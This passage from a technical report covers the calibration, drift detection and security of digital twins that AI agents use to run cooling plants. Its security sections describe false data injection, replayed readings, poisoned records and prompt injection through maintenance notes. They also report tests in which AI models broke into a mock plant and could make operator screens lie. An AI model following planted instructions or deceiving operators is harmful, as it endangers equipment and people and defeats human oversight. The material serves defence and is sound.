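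A low average error is weak evidence that a twin is safe to use for control. According to Dann and colleagues, a simulator can be 99% accurate on average yet fail on one crucial transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly, a form of model exploitation. They suggest measuring error where the relevant policies go, comparing short simulated runs with real ones, and finding the largest gap between simulated and real scores across policies that the engineers did not use to fit the simulator. For the last check, an operator could run a few conservative cooling strategies on the plant for a week each and compare their energy use and temperatures with the twin's predictions.

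### Recovering settings from telemetry

OpenTwin builds a twin from telemetry and keeps it up to date. Zhang, Hossen and colleagues designed the system for open radio access networks, which let a mobile operator combine base stations and control software from different suppliers. The plant is the network, the telemetry includes cell load and signal quality, and the core of the twin is a packet-level simulator. OpenTwin recovers the simulator's settings, tests them by running the simulation again, calibrates the output and monitors the twin for drift. Its action gate uses the twin's recent errors to check whether a proposed action is safe enough.

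The simulator needs settings such as bandwidth, packet size and the distance between sites, which engineers normally enter by hand. The OpenTwin team ran the simulator 300 times with known settings and trained models to infer the settings from the telemetry. The main model uses boosted decision trees on summaries of the readings. A second model, a small Transformer, processes the readings in time order. The table gives both models' average errors for six settings on simulated runs not used in training.

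| Setting | Boosted trees | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Packet size | 4.4% | 26.7% |
| Bandwidth | 10.8% | 24.3% |
| Interval between reports | 23.8% | 11.4% |
| Maximum speed of users' devices | 40.4% | 39.6% |
| Minimum speed of users' devices | 86.2% | 89.3% |
| Buffer size | 146.6% | 126.3% |

The errors for buffer size are so large because the telemetry contains almost no information about it. A buffer holds packets waiting for transmission, and its size limits how long the queue can grow. In these runs the queue stayed far below the limit, so a much larger or smaller limit would have produced the same readings. A control rule that never triggers also has no effect on the telemetry. In a data centre, an agent would need to know the chillers' maximum capacity during a heatwave, but could infer little about it from readings taken in a mild spring.

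In the next stage, the software runs the simulator with the recovered settings and compares the output with the network's telemetry. It then varies the settings over about twenty runs and keeps the closest match. Starting from the trained model's settings, this reduced the deviation from 18.9% to 10.3%, compared with 40.5% for a search that started in the middle of each setting's range. But as the match improved, only about four of the eleven numerical settings moved towards their true values, and the others moved away.

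This can happen because errors in different settings can cancel each other out. Air passing through a rack warms by roughly the rack's heat output in kilowatts divided by the airflow in kilograms per second. To use invented figures, a rack that gives off 10 kW in an airflow of 1 kg/s warms the air by 10 °C, but so does a rack that gives off 5 kW in an airflow of 0.5 kg/s. If the plant measures only temperature, a twin could use either pair of values and match every reading. If the agent then switches off a fan that supplies 0.25 kg/s, the twin would predict a rise of 13.3 °C with the first pair and 20 °C with the second. Any twin that has matched the plant only under its present conditions may predict the effect of a new action badly for the same reason.

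A power meter on the rack or a small, supervised change in fan speed would settle the question. Until then, the operator could keep both versions of the twin. Ruah and colleagues recommend using several models that fit the data and treating disagreement between them as a measure of the twin's uncertainty. The two versions agree on today's temperature, but their predictions for switching off the fan differ by almost 7 °C, so the operator would know to block that action and measure the airflow first. This method can't reveal an error that all the models share. For example, if every version treats the air as evenly mixed, none of them will predict the warm pocket.

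### Calibrating the twin's output

With inferred settings alone, OpenTwin's simulator did not match the network closely. Across seven network sizes, from 4 cells to 16, its median error was between 14.4% and 34.9%. The software therefore corrects the simulator's output as each new report arrives. In its simplest form, the correction is

plant reading ≈ a × twin output + b,

and the software keeps re-estimating the scale a and the offset b. Calibration brought the median error down to between 2.7% and 6.5%. At five of the seven sizes, this was no larger than the difference between two runs of the simulator with the same settings and different random seeds.

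If the software discounts old readings slowly, its correction lags behind changes in the network, and if it discounts them quickly, the correction follows random noise. When each reading has 99% of the weight of the next one, a reading from 100 steps ago still has 37% of the weight of the newest. At 90%, its weight is close to zero. OpenTwin blends two filters, one suited to gradual changes and one that adapts quickly to sudden ones, and gives more weight to whichever has predicted better recently. In 12 paired runs, half of them with an injected drift, the average error was 10.59% for the first filter, 8.72% for the second and 5.89% for the blend.

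Calibration can also hide problems. It leaves the wrong settings in the simulator and only makes the output look right under current conditions. It also depends on the plant's sensors being correct. If a thermometer drifts slowly, the software can adjust b to follow it, and the calibrated twin will then agree with the faulty sensor. An operator should record a and b over time and investigate a steady change in either, even when the calibrated error is small.

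### Detecting drift

When the network has changed too much for calibration to correct, OpenTwin recovers the settings again and restarts the simulator. False alarms waste time, because simulating eight seconds of a small network takes about two minutes. A fixed error threshold would produce too many of them, since over thousands of checks, noise will eventually push the measured error above the threshold by chance.

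OpenTwin's alarm accumulates evidence over many readings. It first expresses the deviation between the calibrated twin and the plant as a score z, the number of standard deviations above its normal level. In the published tests the normal deviation was 2.813%, with a standard deviation of 1.434 percentage points, so a deviation of 5.68% gives z = 2. The evidence starts at 1, and each reading multiplies it by

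exp(δz − δ²/2),

where δ is the size of the shift that the alarm is looking for, also in standard deviations. The alarm goes off when the evidence reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm budget.

With δ = 1 and a 5% budget, the threshold is 20. A reading with z = 2 multiplies the evidence by exp(1.5), or 4.48. A second such reading brings it to 20.1 and triggers the alarm. A single reading with z = 3 raises the evidence only to 12.2, which does not trigger the alarm. If the next reading is normal, with z = 0, it multiplies the evidence by 0.61, lowering it to 7.4.

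The false-alarm budget works like the odds in a fair game. A gambler who starts with £1, never borrows and plays only fair games has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching £20. Similarly, while the twin matches the plant, the evidence of drift does not grow on average, so its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however often the software checks. In simulations of 5,000 readings without drift, with the budget at 5% and a check at every reading, OpenTwin raised a false alarm in 2.3% of runs. A conventional test designed for a single check did so in 51%.

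The full system combines several values of δ because the size of a shift isn't known in advance. It normally uses a stricter budget of one in 1,000. In simulation, it detected a shift of half a standard deviation after an average of 68.9 readings, and a shift of three standard deviations after an average of 2.5. For a cooling loop with a reading every five minutes, those delays would be nearly six hours and about 12 minutes.

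The guarantee has weaknesses that would matter in a cooling plant. The budget applies separately to each period between resets, so false alarms can add up over a year. The guarantee also requires that, while the twin is sound, earlier readings give no reason to expect the next z to be above zero. A twin that is slightly wrong every hot afternoon would violate this condition and could set off the alarm without any new drift. Engineers would need to allow for the daily pattern and define the normal level with data from every season.

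A long quiet period can also slow the alarm. In the simple version with δ = 1, ten readings at z = 0 reduce the evidence to 0.007. If a drift then begins with z = 2, the alarm goes off after six readings, compared with two from a fresh start. Zhang, Hossen and colleagues acknowledge this extra delay, but their main bound on the delay covers only a drift that begins at a reset. Regular resets would shorten the delay, but each one would add a new chance of a false alarm.

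The team also tested the system on a complete 5G software stack, with a software link in place of the radio channel. The network's software and the twin's simulator had only four measurements in common. In 12 ten-minute runs without a change in traffic, the calibrated twin's average error on these measurements ranged from 0.2% to 4.9%. Another eight runs each contained a planned change. The alarm caught five of these changes, each one reading after it began, and also caught an unplanned failure of a traffic source. One of the three missed changes occurred while the twin was already updating its settings. In the other two, calibration followed the change closely enough to prevent an alarm.

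Calibration did no harm when it adjusted the twin to a real change in traffic. If it adjusted the twin to readings from a drifting thermometer, the operator would lose the warning, because the alarm responds only to the deviation that remains after calibration. Even if the alarm did go off, OpenTwin would recover its settings from recent telemetry. That is the right response if the plant has changed, but if a sensor had failed, it would build the error into the twin. Before a cooling twin updates its settings, someone should check any suspect sensor against a second instrument.

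### Whether AI agents notice bad sensors

In the RISE trial with a simulated timber kiln, none of the tested models identified the drifting moisture sensor, although a language-model agent could in principle check a sensor as an engineer would, by comparing it with other instruments and reading the maintenance log. Elektroniktidningen's article on the trial doesn't name the models, say how many runs each one had, or compare them with a conventional alarm or a human operator. The trial shows that such agents can miss a damaging fault, but not how often they would miss one or whether another method would have caught it.

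The researchers at RISE think agents need more information about what the readings mean. For example, 50 °C may be normal in a timber kiln but a sign of serious trouble in a cooling system. They are developing ways to label industrial data with the quantity measured, the sensor's location, the unit and the plausible range. The trial is part of OTTO, a project that Vinnova's *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability* (2026) lists as running until April 2029, with pilots planned in real environments. Better labels would help an agent reject an impossible reading, but they would help less with a slow drift, which can cause damage while staying within the plausible range.

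*AgenticTwin* (Hasan, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026) uses a trained classifier to detect faults and language models only to explain them. The data are eight months of temperature, dew point and relative humidity readings, taken every ten minutes at a weather station in Jena, Germany. The twin predicts each reading from earlier ones, the time of day, the season and the physical relations between the three quantities. The classifier receives the reading, the prediction and the difference between them.

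The team added four kinds of artificial fault to the data: sudden spikes, gradual drift, sensors stuck at one value, and replays of old readings. The best classifier, a small neural network, had an F1 score of 0.98 when at most one fault occurred at a time and 0.94 when several could occur together. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of faults that the classifier finds. Recall was 0.95 for single faults and 0.90 for multiple faults. A support vector machine, another common method, had a recall of only 0.40 on the same inputs.

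These scores look much better than the kiln result, but the two tests are hard to compare. The classifier was trained and tested on artificial faults from the same formulas, and real sensors deteriorate less neatly. Hasan and colleagues give no separate score for drift, the fault that the kiln agents missed. They also don't report how well a classifier would do without the twin, so it is unclear how much the residual helps. Since the twin predicts from earlier readings of the same sensors, its predictions might follow a slow enough drift. Nothing controls the weather, so the data also include no case of a controller hiding a sensor's error, as happened with the air handler.

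The results also do not show whether the language models would notice a fault, because the models received the classifier's label along with the data. Hasan and colleagues tested 15 models and scored each diagnosis by how similar its meaning was to a reference answer from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the models could consult a file describing each type of fault, the average diagnosis score rose from 0.69 to 0.84. But Gemini had used the same file to write the reference answers, so a model could improve its score just by repeating the file's wording.

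Other industrial tests tend to have agents use sensor readings to find faults in the equipment. *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (2026) has agents diagnose a simulated appliance and treats the appliance's faults as the cause of abnormal readings. It describes another benchmark, FailureSensorIQ, as a test of matching failure modes to the right sensors. An agent faced with a drifting sensor has to consider that the equipment may be fine and the reading wrong.

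An agent may have the data it needs and still not use it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several language-model agents worked together. In most of the runs, the record already contained evidence that could have stopped the failure, but no agent used it. Agents detected a problem in a third of the runs but never fully corrected it. Controls that would have helped included checking the agents' beliefs against their environment. The runs did not involve plant sensors, and AI tools helped annotate them. Because the sample included only failures, it can't show how often such systems fail.

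In a cooling loop, ordinary software outside the agent can check the twin by comparing each important sensor with the twin and with a related instrument. If they continue to disagree, the software can alert a technician. Until the technician finds the cause, it can limit the agent to giving advice on any setpoint that depends on the suspect sensor. A language model can help by searching the maintenance notes for a recent repair or recalibration.

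## Protecting measurements, models and commands from tampering

A language-model agent that finds a sensor reading that doesn't match the twin may search the maintenance notes for an explanation. An intruder who can edit the notes could add a false entry saying that a technician recalibrated the sensor that morning. The agent might then dismiss the only sign of tampering. A check that works well on ordinary faults, such as a worn thermometer, can fail against an intruder who knows about it, because ordinary faults don't come with false explanations.

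Security engineers start from a threat model, a statement of what an attacker might want, know and be able to change. In a cooling loop, the attacker might want to damage a chiller, interrupt computing or exaggerate the energy savings that determine a vendor's fee. The attacker might be a stranger, an employee or someone using a supplier's stolen remote-access account, and could tamper with the sensors, the channel that synchronizes the twin with the plant, the stored history and model parameters, the agent's instructions and tools, or the commands sent to the equipment.

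Cooling systems are realistic targets. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, describes research by Amir Zaltzman of the security firm Claroty, which shows that data centres' power and cooling systems can create attack paths. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that hackers in France recently manipulated supermarket refrigeration to spoil food and start fires.

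### False readings that agree with one another

An intruder who controls a sensor can hide an overheating rack or make the agent waste energy on a cool one. The twin offers some protection because it predicts each reading from the others, and a false reading usually leaves a large residual, or difference between the measured and predicted values. But if the intruder changes several readings so that they still agree with each other, there may be no residual.

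Suppose two branch pipes join a main pipe, and each pipe has a water meter. The branches carry 40 and 60 litres a minute, so the main carries 100. The check subtracts the two branch readings from the main reading.

| Case | Branch 1 | Branch 2 | Main | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | 40 | 60 | 100 | 0 |
| One meter altered | 50 | 60 | 100 | −10 |
| Two meters altered consistently | 50 | 60 | 110 | 0 |

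The check catches the single false reading but can't identify which meter is wrong. Either branch meter could be reading 10 too high, or the main meter 10 too low. The check misses the consistent pair of false readings, and a more sensitive alarm would not help because the difference is exactly zero.

The main flow is the sum of the two branch flows, so any two of the three readings are enough to calculate the third. To guarantee detection, the operator therefore needs two meters that the intruder can't alter. If the main meter and one branch meter are trustworthy, any change to the other branch meter breaks the sum. If only the main meter is trustworthy, the intruder can add 10 to one branch reading and subtract 10 from the other without changing their sum. The trusted meters also have to measure different flows, because two meters on the same branch would give no information about the other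 branch.

The same argument works for larger systems. If x is the list of unknown quantities and z the list of readings, a simple model of the plant is

z = Hx + noise,

where the matrix H describes how each reading depends on the unknowns. Adding Hc to the readings produces what the meters would have shown if the true state had been x + c. The estimate moves by c and the residual stays the same. A defender has to protect enough meters that every possible c, other than zero, would change at least one protected reading. That takes at least as many protected meters as there are unknowns.

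Power grid operators estimate flows and voltages from many meters and use residuals to reject bad readings. *Vulnerabilities of Smart Grid State Estimation against False Data Injection Attack* (2014), a review, explains that these checks are vulnerable to false data injection. Liu, Ning and Reiter introduced this problem in a 2009 conference paper, *False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids*, and later studies such as *Data Framing Attack on State Estimation* (2013) built on it. One defence in the review is to identify which sensors need protection, though some of the early methods cover only a simplified, linear model of the grid.

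To get false data past existing checks, an intruder needs to know how the readings depend on one another. Mohammad (2018), in *Smart False Data Injection attacks against State Estimation in Power Grid*, showed that someone who knows the system's configuration could do this. The paper also describes a financial motive, since false line-flow readings could shift electricity prices at chosen points on the grid. An intruder seeking this profit would want the equipment to keep running normally, so an operator who looks only for damage could miss the attack.

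A twin makes it harder to falsify measurements consistently because it connects more quantities, but an intruder can still do it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a hall's servers give off 504 kW of heat, and chilled water flows through the air handlers at 24 kg/s and warms by 5 °C. The heat that the water removes, in kilowatts, is about 4.2 times the flow times the temperature rise, which matches the servers' output. If a pump slows until the flow is 20 kg/s, the water warms by 6 °C and the two still match. An intruder who keeps reporting the old flow and temperatures would satisfy the twin's heat balance while hiding the slow pump. A separate electricity meter on the pump could expose the deception, because pump power varies roughly with the cube of speed and would have fallen by about 42%.

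The best-known example is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that attacked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. It recorded normal readings and replayed them while the centrifuges ran at damaging speeds, so operators had no reason to intervene. *Security Attacks and Solutions for Digital Twins* (Suhail, Jurdak and Hussain, 2022) describes how Stuxnet intercepted and modified data travelling to and from the plant's controllers.

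An operator can test for replayed readings by making a small change at a random time, such as raising a setpoint by 0.3 °C, and checking for the response, which old readings won't show. The test slightly reduces efficiency, and it fails if the intruder can see the change and simulate the right response, as someone with a copy of the twin might be able to do.

### Old data presented as new

An intruder on the channel between plant and twin can make a warming rack look cooler than it is by delaying the readings, without understanding the physics. Dropped messages can have a similar effect if the software fills each gap with the last value it received.

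Such tampering may show up as timestamps that fall behind, missing messages or a sequence of readings that repeats exactly. Real sensors are noisy, so an hour of temperatures that matched an earlier hour to two decimal places would be suspicious. But network faults also cause delays and gaps, and the operator will usually have to respond before knowing the cause.

Signed telemetry lets the receiver easily reject altered and replayed messages. The sensor, or a small computer next to it, uses a secret key to calculate a code from the reading, the sensor's identity, the time and a counter that goes up with every message. The receiver checks the code before accepting the reading. Any change to the message makes the check fail, a repeated counter value reveals a replay, and a skipped value reveals a missing message. The timestamp reveals a delay, as long as the intruder can't change the clocks.

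In the simplest scheme, the sensor and the twin share one secret key, so an intruder on the twin's server could use it to forge readings for other systems. A digital signature avoids this because the sensor signs with a private key and the twin checks with a public key, which can't produce new signatures.

A valid signature shows where a message came from, not whether the reading is correct. If someone warms a thermometer by hand, the sensor will sign the false temperature. Many old sensors can't sign messages, so engineers may add a gateway that signs for a group of them. The wires between the sensors and the gateway are still unprotected.

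Designers also have to decide what happens when a signature check fails. The software could treat the reading as missing, limit the agent to giving advice and leave the local controllers at a conservative setpoint. An intruder could then force the plant into that mode just by blocking messages, so the fallback has to be safe for days, not just minutes.

### A stolen twin as a rehearsal space

Sandworm, a Russian military hacking unit, spent months learning the control logic of Ukrainian substations before it tripped their circuit breakers in October 2022, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The account shows how long an attacker may spend learning how a plant works, although it doesn't involve a digital twin. A stolen twin could shorten that work because it already contains much of the same knowledge in runnable form.

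An intruder with a copy of the digital twin could find out which combinations of settings overheat a rack, how long each one takes and which false readings would keep the residual small. Practising on the copy avoids the risk of setting off the real plant's alarms and leaves no trace in its records, and the intruder can reset the simulation after each failed attempt.

Suhail and colleagues distinguish two modes of operation with different risks. In simulation mode, the twin runs without a live connection to the plant, so an intruder can learn from it but can't use it to send automatic commands. In replication mode, the twin follows the plant through live data. If the twin also sends changes back to the plant automatically, altering its state can amount to attacking the equipment directly. An engineer who needs a twin only for practice should therefore use a disconnected copy, although an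 attacker could still benefit from stealing it.

Theft of a twin may show up only as an unusual download. If the intruder works on the operator's own twin server, the logs may contain simulation runs that repeatedly approach a safety limit without matching any engineer's test plan. The main defences are to restrict who can run or export the twin, keep track of suppliers' copies and delete unneeded copies. Suhail and colleagues point out that archived twins remain useful to an attacker after the original equipment is gone, especially if the next system reuses the design.

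The underlying data need similar protection. CISA and its partners warn that collecting a plant's operating data in one place can help attackers target particular engineering effects. A twin's archive is such a collection, and it may also contain trade secrets and personal information that an intruder could exploit without interfering with the plant.

An operator can't revoke a stolen twin the way they can a stolen password. Keeping a few sensors and alarm thresholds out of the twin is a better precaution than making it less accurate, which would reduce its value to a thief but also worsen the agent's decisions. An intruder can't use the stolen twin to practise evading the sensors and thresholds it leaves out, and the operator still has some independent evidence after a theft. The drawback is that data from those sensors can't be used to improve the twin's estimates.

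### Altered parameters and poisoned records

An intruder who changes the twin's parameters can make a dangerous action look safe to the agent and the action gate. Suppose the intruder changes a chiller's maximum capacity in the twin's file from 1,000 kW to 1,300 kW. In mild weather the chiller never reaches either limit, so the change doesn't affect the twin's predictions and produces no residual. During a heatwave, the twin wrongly predicts that the plant can manage with another chiller switched off. The agent switches it off, and the hall overheats.

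The operator therefore has to protect the parameters directly. Software can calculate a digital fingerprint of the approved model file and block any file whose fingerprint differs. A second person can approve every change, and a log on a separate server can record who made it. Waiting for approval slows urgent corrections, and frequent automatic calibration makes it impractical to approve every new number. One compromise is to let the software adjust a few parameters within narrow ranges and require approval for the rest, including equipment limits.

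Suhail and colleagues propose keeping the change history on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries are very difficult to alter unnoticed. This could help when an equipment maker, a software vendor and an operator don't trust one another's records. A single operator would get much of the benefit from a signed log on a separate server, which is easier to maintain. Neither method can show that a parameter was correct when someone entered it.

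Data poisoning works more slowly. The intruder falsifies records that engineers will later use to retrain the twin or the agent, and the effect can persist after the intruder has lost access. The rarer the condition, the fewer records the intruder has to change. A year contains 105,120 five-minute records, of which perhaps 40 (an invented figure) show the fans running slowly on a hot day. If an intruder lowers the recorded rack temperature by 3 °C in 20 of those 40, the average for that condition falls by 1.5 °C. This changes about one record in 5,000 and lowers the average for the whole year by less than a thousandth of a degree.

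A twin retrained on those records could underestimate the danger of running fans slowly on hot days. An agent trained in that twin would learn to run them slowly, and an action gate that relied on the same twin would allow it. Gradually falsifying live readings can have a similar effect without altering the archive, because automatic calibration may adjust the twin to match the false readings.

Engineers can look for poisoned data by comparing each retrained twin with the previous version under many separate conditions, including rare ones. This comparison would reveal a 1.5 °C change on hot days with slow fans even if the overall error had barely moved. Engineers also need a set of trusted records that the retraining software can read but not edit. Real changes to the plant will produce differences too, so staff will have to investigate, and the operator may have to run an outdated twin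 in the meantime.

### Instructions hidden in text

A language-model agent can also receive false information or commands through documents. In a prompt injection, an intruder puts instructions in text that the agent will read, hoping the model will follow them as if they came from the operator. CISA and its partners list this as a cybersecurity risk specific to AI.

A language model may follow commands planted in a document because the operator's request, the developer's rules and the document's contents all reach it as one sequence of text. Developers can mark the boundaries and train the model to ignore such commands, but they can't guarantee that it always will. An industrial agent might encounter them in supplier emails, equipment manuals, maintenance reports, work orders, alarm descriptions or the descriptions of its own tools. A control policy that receives only numbers isn't exposed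 to this attack, though it remains vulnerable to false readings.

What the intruder gains depends on the agent's permissions. An agent that only summarizes alarms could leave one out. An agent that can change setpoints could warm a hall, and one that can read plant data and send email could leak the data. The attack may show up as a tool call unrelated to the operator's request. Investigators will find the source more easily if the log links each call to the documents the model had read beforehand.

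False facts are harder to filter than hidden commands because a false recalibration note looks like the hundreds of genuine ones in a maintenance archive, where a document telling an AI system to ignore its rules would look odd. The agent shouldn't be able to dismiss a sensor alarm because of a note alone. It could instead check the sensor's status in a database that only authorized technicians can change, or ask for a second measurement.

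Designers can also have a model without control tools read the documents and fill in a form with fixed fields, such as the sensor number, the date and the type of work. The agent that can change setpoints receives only the form. This keeps free text away from that agent, although a false date can still get through. The form also leaves out some of the context that makes a language model useful, such as a remark that a technician is still working inside an air handler.

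None of these measures is reliable enough to justify broad permissions. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion piece, argues that a tool for predicting motor maintenance shouldn't automatically have permission to change the motor's speed, edit operators' displays and rewrite inspection records. It also recommends enforcing limits outside the agent, so that a gateway rejects a forbidden setpoint regardless of what the agent has read.

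### The command path and the Booz Allen tests

An intruder on the command path can bypass the twin, the agent and the action gate and send instructions straight to the equipment. Signs of this may include a command in a controller's log that the agent never issued, or a fan running at a speed nobody requested. Equipment should accept commands only from the gateway that checks each command's target and expiry time. But an intruder who takes over the gateway can use its valid credentials, and may be able to alter the readings that would reveal the attack.

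Booz Allen Hamilton, a US consultancy that sells cybersecurity services, tested how well AI models could carry out such attacks. It published the study on 6 October 2026, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) ("Booz Allen warns of extremely fast AI attacks on industrial systems"). The tests took place in an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, that imitated a manufacturing plant with business, intermediate and production network zones. Its equipment included real controllers, a motor drive, a robotic arm and a SCADA platform, the software that operators use to monitor and command a plant.

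The models met the objective in all eight scenarios. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), the testers told the models the network's boundaries but gave them no source code, engineering documents or guidance on industrial systems. One run took little more than 16 minutes from the break-in at the network's edge to the model's first actions in the control zone. Townsend's *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (2026) gives the same figure. In another scenario, a model found the robotic arm, gained administrative control and moved it.

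The SCADA scenario is the most relevant to a loop with a digital twin. A model first edited the wrong version of the operators' display, saw no effect, then found the version in use and took over the control-room screen. It also discovered that one gateway had authenticated connections to 14 industrial devices, including every programmable controller it had identified, and noted that it could send commands while making "the operator screens lie". Eurasia Review points out that the model inferred this capability. The test did not show false process measurements deceiving a real operator.

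In a cooling plant, the same gateway might send telemetry to the twin and deliver the agent's setpoints. Someone who controlled it could slow a fan and report the old speed, and the twin would receive no sign of the change. It is safer to send some measurements to operators by a route that bypasses the gateway.

In the tests, the models had to get human approval before exploiting a vulnerability or taking any action with a physical effect. The tests therefore show what AI models can do for an attacker who supervises them, but not that the same models could attack a working plant alone. According to InfoCom, citing The Register, Booz Allen used two advanced models from leading providers and declined to name them, which makes the results harder to check.

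Nobody has independently replicated the tests, and Booz Allen chose both the laboratory and the objectives. Even if the eight scenarios had been a random sample of industrial attacks, eight successes out of eight would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 69%. The 16-minute figure comes from a single run, so it is better to treat it as a warning about speed than as a typical time.

Two other security firms have reported related results. Frenos tested ten models on attack planning for simulated water and power systems. The best three commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts, compared with 36.2% for the best foreign open-weight model and 5.2% for the best American one. But the plans sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access the model didn't have, according to Yeni Şafak. Forescout's researchers used Claude to adapt a known attack from one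 industrial controller to another device, Cybersecurity Dive reports. They said significant hurdles remained before an AI model could do this without human guidance.

Evidence from real intrusions is even more limited. In May 2026, the industrial-security firm Dragos reported that an intruder had used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to explore the networks of several Mexican government organisations and identify a water-system interface as a route towards industrial controls. Help Net Security says there was no evidence that the intruder reached those controls. It also reports recent attacks that disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days, but nobody has publicly attributed those attacks to AI.

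In the Booz Allen tests, the models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, as a skilled engineer could have done. The immediate lesson for operators is to fix familiar weaknesses sooner. A defence that depends on a person noticing an intrusion and responding within an hour may now be too slow, even against known techniques.

### Defences and what they cost

No single defence covers every entry point. The table lists the main choices, what each one can miss and what the operator gives up.

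| Defence | Tampering it helps prevent or expose | What can still get through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network separation | Movement from an office computer or the twin to the controllers | Misuse of a permitted connection | New equipment, rules to maintain and slower repairs |
| One-way data link | Commands and malware travelling from the twin back to the plant | False readings on their way out | No setpoint changes or remote maintenance over the link |
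| Signed telemetry | Altered, replayed and delayed messages | False readings from a tampered sensor | New devices or gateways, and keys to manage |
| Independent sensors | Consistent false readings and false displays | An intruder who reaches both sets of sensors | Installation, calibration and more false alarms |
| Narrow permissions | Hidden instructions and stolen agent credentials | Harmful actions within the permitted range | Lost savings and more work for operators |

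Network separation divides the plant's systems into zones and allows only certain connections between them. In the Booz Allen tests, firewalls and separation slowed some attempts and blocked others, though the models often found another route. SANS reports a similar pattern in real incidents, where intruders moved quickly through flat networks but the same intrusions were slower and easier to notice in well-structured ones. This delay is useful only if someone is watching the alarms and has the authority to disconnect the agent.

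*Critical Infrastructure Under Attack* (Capra, Forbes and colleagues, 2026) describes how many operators relied for decades on isolating the whole plant. A twin weakens that isolation because it needs live data. The usual alternative, zero trust, requires every user and device to prove its identity and permission for each connection, even inside the plant. In an April 2026 survey by Booz Allen, the obstacles to zero trust in industrial systems included old equipment that can't support modern security controls, a shortage of staff with both operating and security expertise, and the need to keep plants running. Booz Allen sells help with these problems, but they are plausible for a data centre that can't switch off its cooling to replace a controller.

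A one-way link offers stronger separation. In an optical version, the plant's side has only a transmitter and the twin's side only a receiver, so no signal can travel back. Such a link suits a twin that monitors the plant or advises operators. Because the receiver can't send a request for a lost message, the plant has to send important data more than once.

An agent that changes setpoints needs to send commands to the plant. The operator can keep the one-way link for telemetry and add a separate return path that accepts only a short message in a fixed format, containing a setpoint's name, its new value and an expiry time. An intruder could still request a bad value within the limits, but couldn't use the path to upload software or browse the control network. The operator then has a second system to maintain, and engineers can't repair the controllers through the same connection.

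Independent sensors are most useful where a false reading could hide a hazard. Protecting a sensor on every rack would be expensive, so an operator might choose the hottest rack in each row, the chilled-water supply and the power supply to the pumps. These sensors need separate wiring and a display that doesn't depend on the main gateway. CISA and its partners also recommend training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage readings and their own senses. For example, a technician may be able to hear that a fan has stopped without relying on the gateway.

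The energy savings lost by narrowing an agent's permissions are easier to estimate. In the DCVerse simulation, control of the chilled-water temperature added about one percentage point to the energy savings. An operator who withheld that control would lose the extra savings but remove one way for an intruder to misuse the agent. That might be worthwhile for a small site, while a very large one might prefer to keep the control and spend some of the money it saves on stronger protection.

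Some of the most effective protections are physical. In one Booz Allen run, a local-control setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. Similar switches could protect chillers that the agent never needs to start, though someone would have to walk to the machine to start it. Safety interlocks also need to be on a separate network from the agent, because an intruder on a shared network may be able to reach them. According to Suhail and colleagues, the Triton malware got into the networks of a Saudi petrochemical plant to target its safety systems.

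If an intruder gets in, abruptly disconnecting equipment can create another hazard, so the operator needs a rehearsed way to withdraw the agent's access while the local controllers keep the hall cool. The twin's latest backup may contain altered parameters or false readings. Engineers should therefore return to a version from before the intrusion, check it against independent measurements and exclude the suspect records from retraining. To do this, they need to keep old versions for longer than an intruder is likely to go unnoticed, and protect every copy from theft.

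## Limiting what the twin reveals about people and processes

A digital twin can reveal private information even if nobody breaks into it. A supplier with permission to read a data centre's cooling load could work out when the largest customer's servers are busy. Encryption doesn't prevent this because, as *Privacy-Aware Smart Metering* (2018) explains, the legitimate recipient of the data may be the one drawing unwanted conclusions. The operator therefore has to limit what each recipient learns while still giving the controller readings good enough to run the plant.

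### What the readings reveal

Electricity readings reveal habits because people switch things on when they wake up, cook or come home. *Data Security and Trading Framework for Smart Grids in Neighborhood Area Networks* describes studies that detected appliances that drew more than 50 W and identified films from how screen brightness changed a television's power use. A twin that controls a home's heating may also hold room temperatures and thermostat changes. Location data in a twin of a road or radio network can show where someone sleeps and works.

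A patient's twin simulates one person's body or illness, so it contains health information. A twin that adjusts insulin doses, for example, would have to estimate when the patient eats and how their blood sugar responds.

In a factory, the most valuable secret may be the combination of temperature, pressure and timing that gives the best product. *Digital Twin in Industries* (2024) lists production data, operating models and system configurations among the things attackers can steal. A competitor with a good simulator could also try to infer the factory's settings from its temperatures and power use, much as OpenTwin inferred a network's settings from its telemetry. Only settings that affect these readings can leak this way.

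Removing names from the data gives little protection. Voyez, Allard and colleagues (2022), in *Unique in the Smart Grid*, studied about 2.5 million French homes whose meters recorded power every half hour. On average, five consecutive readings distinguished more than 90% of homes from all the others. Someone who knew two and a half hours of a home's readings, perhaps from an energy app, could find that home in a dataset without names and see the rest of its readings for the year. *Trustworthiness in Digital Twin Systems* (2026) warns that exchanging data between systems can allow similar matches.

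### How well an attack can detect an empty home

Yilmaz and Siraj (2020), in *Avoiding Occupancy Detection from Smart Meter using Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested whether power readings show if anyone is at home. Their data covered five Swiss homes over more than six months, with a power reading every second and a record of when each home was occupied. They trained a neural network on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. It was correct 92% to 99.7% of the time, depending on the home and the season.

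Those percentages make the attack look better than it was, because the homes were usually occupied. In one of them, always answering "occupied" would have been correct about 91% of the time. A fairer measure is the AUC, the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random occupied moment than to a random empty one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The network scored between 0.84 and 0.99, so the readings revealed occupancy, although an attacker without labelled data from the same homes might do worse.

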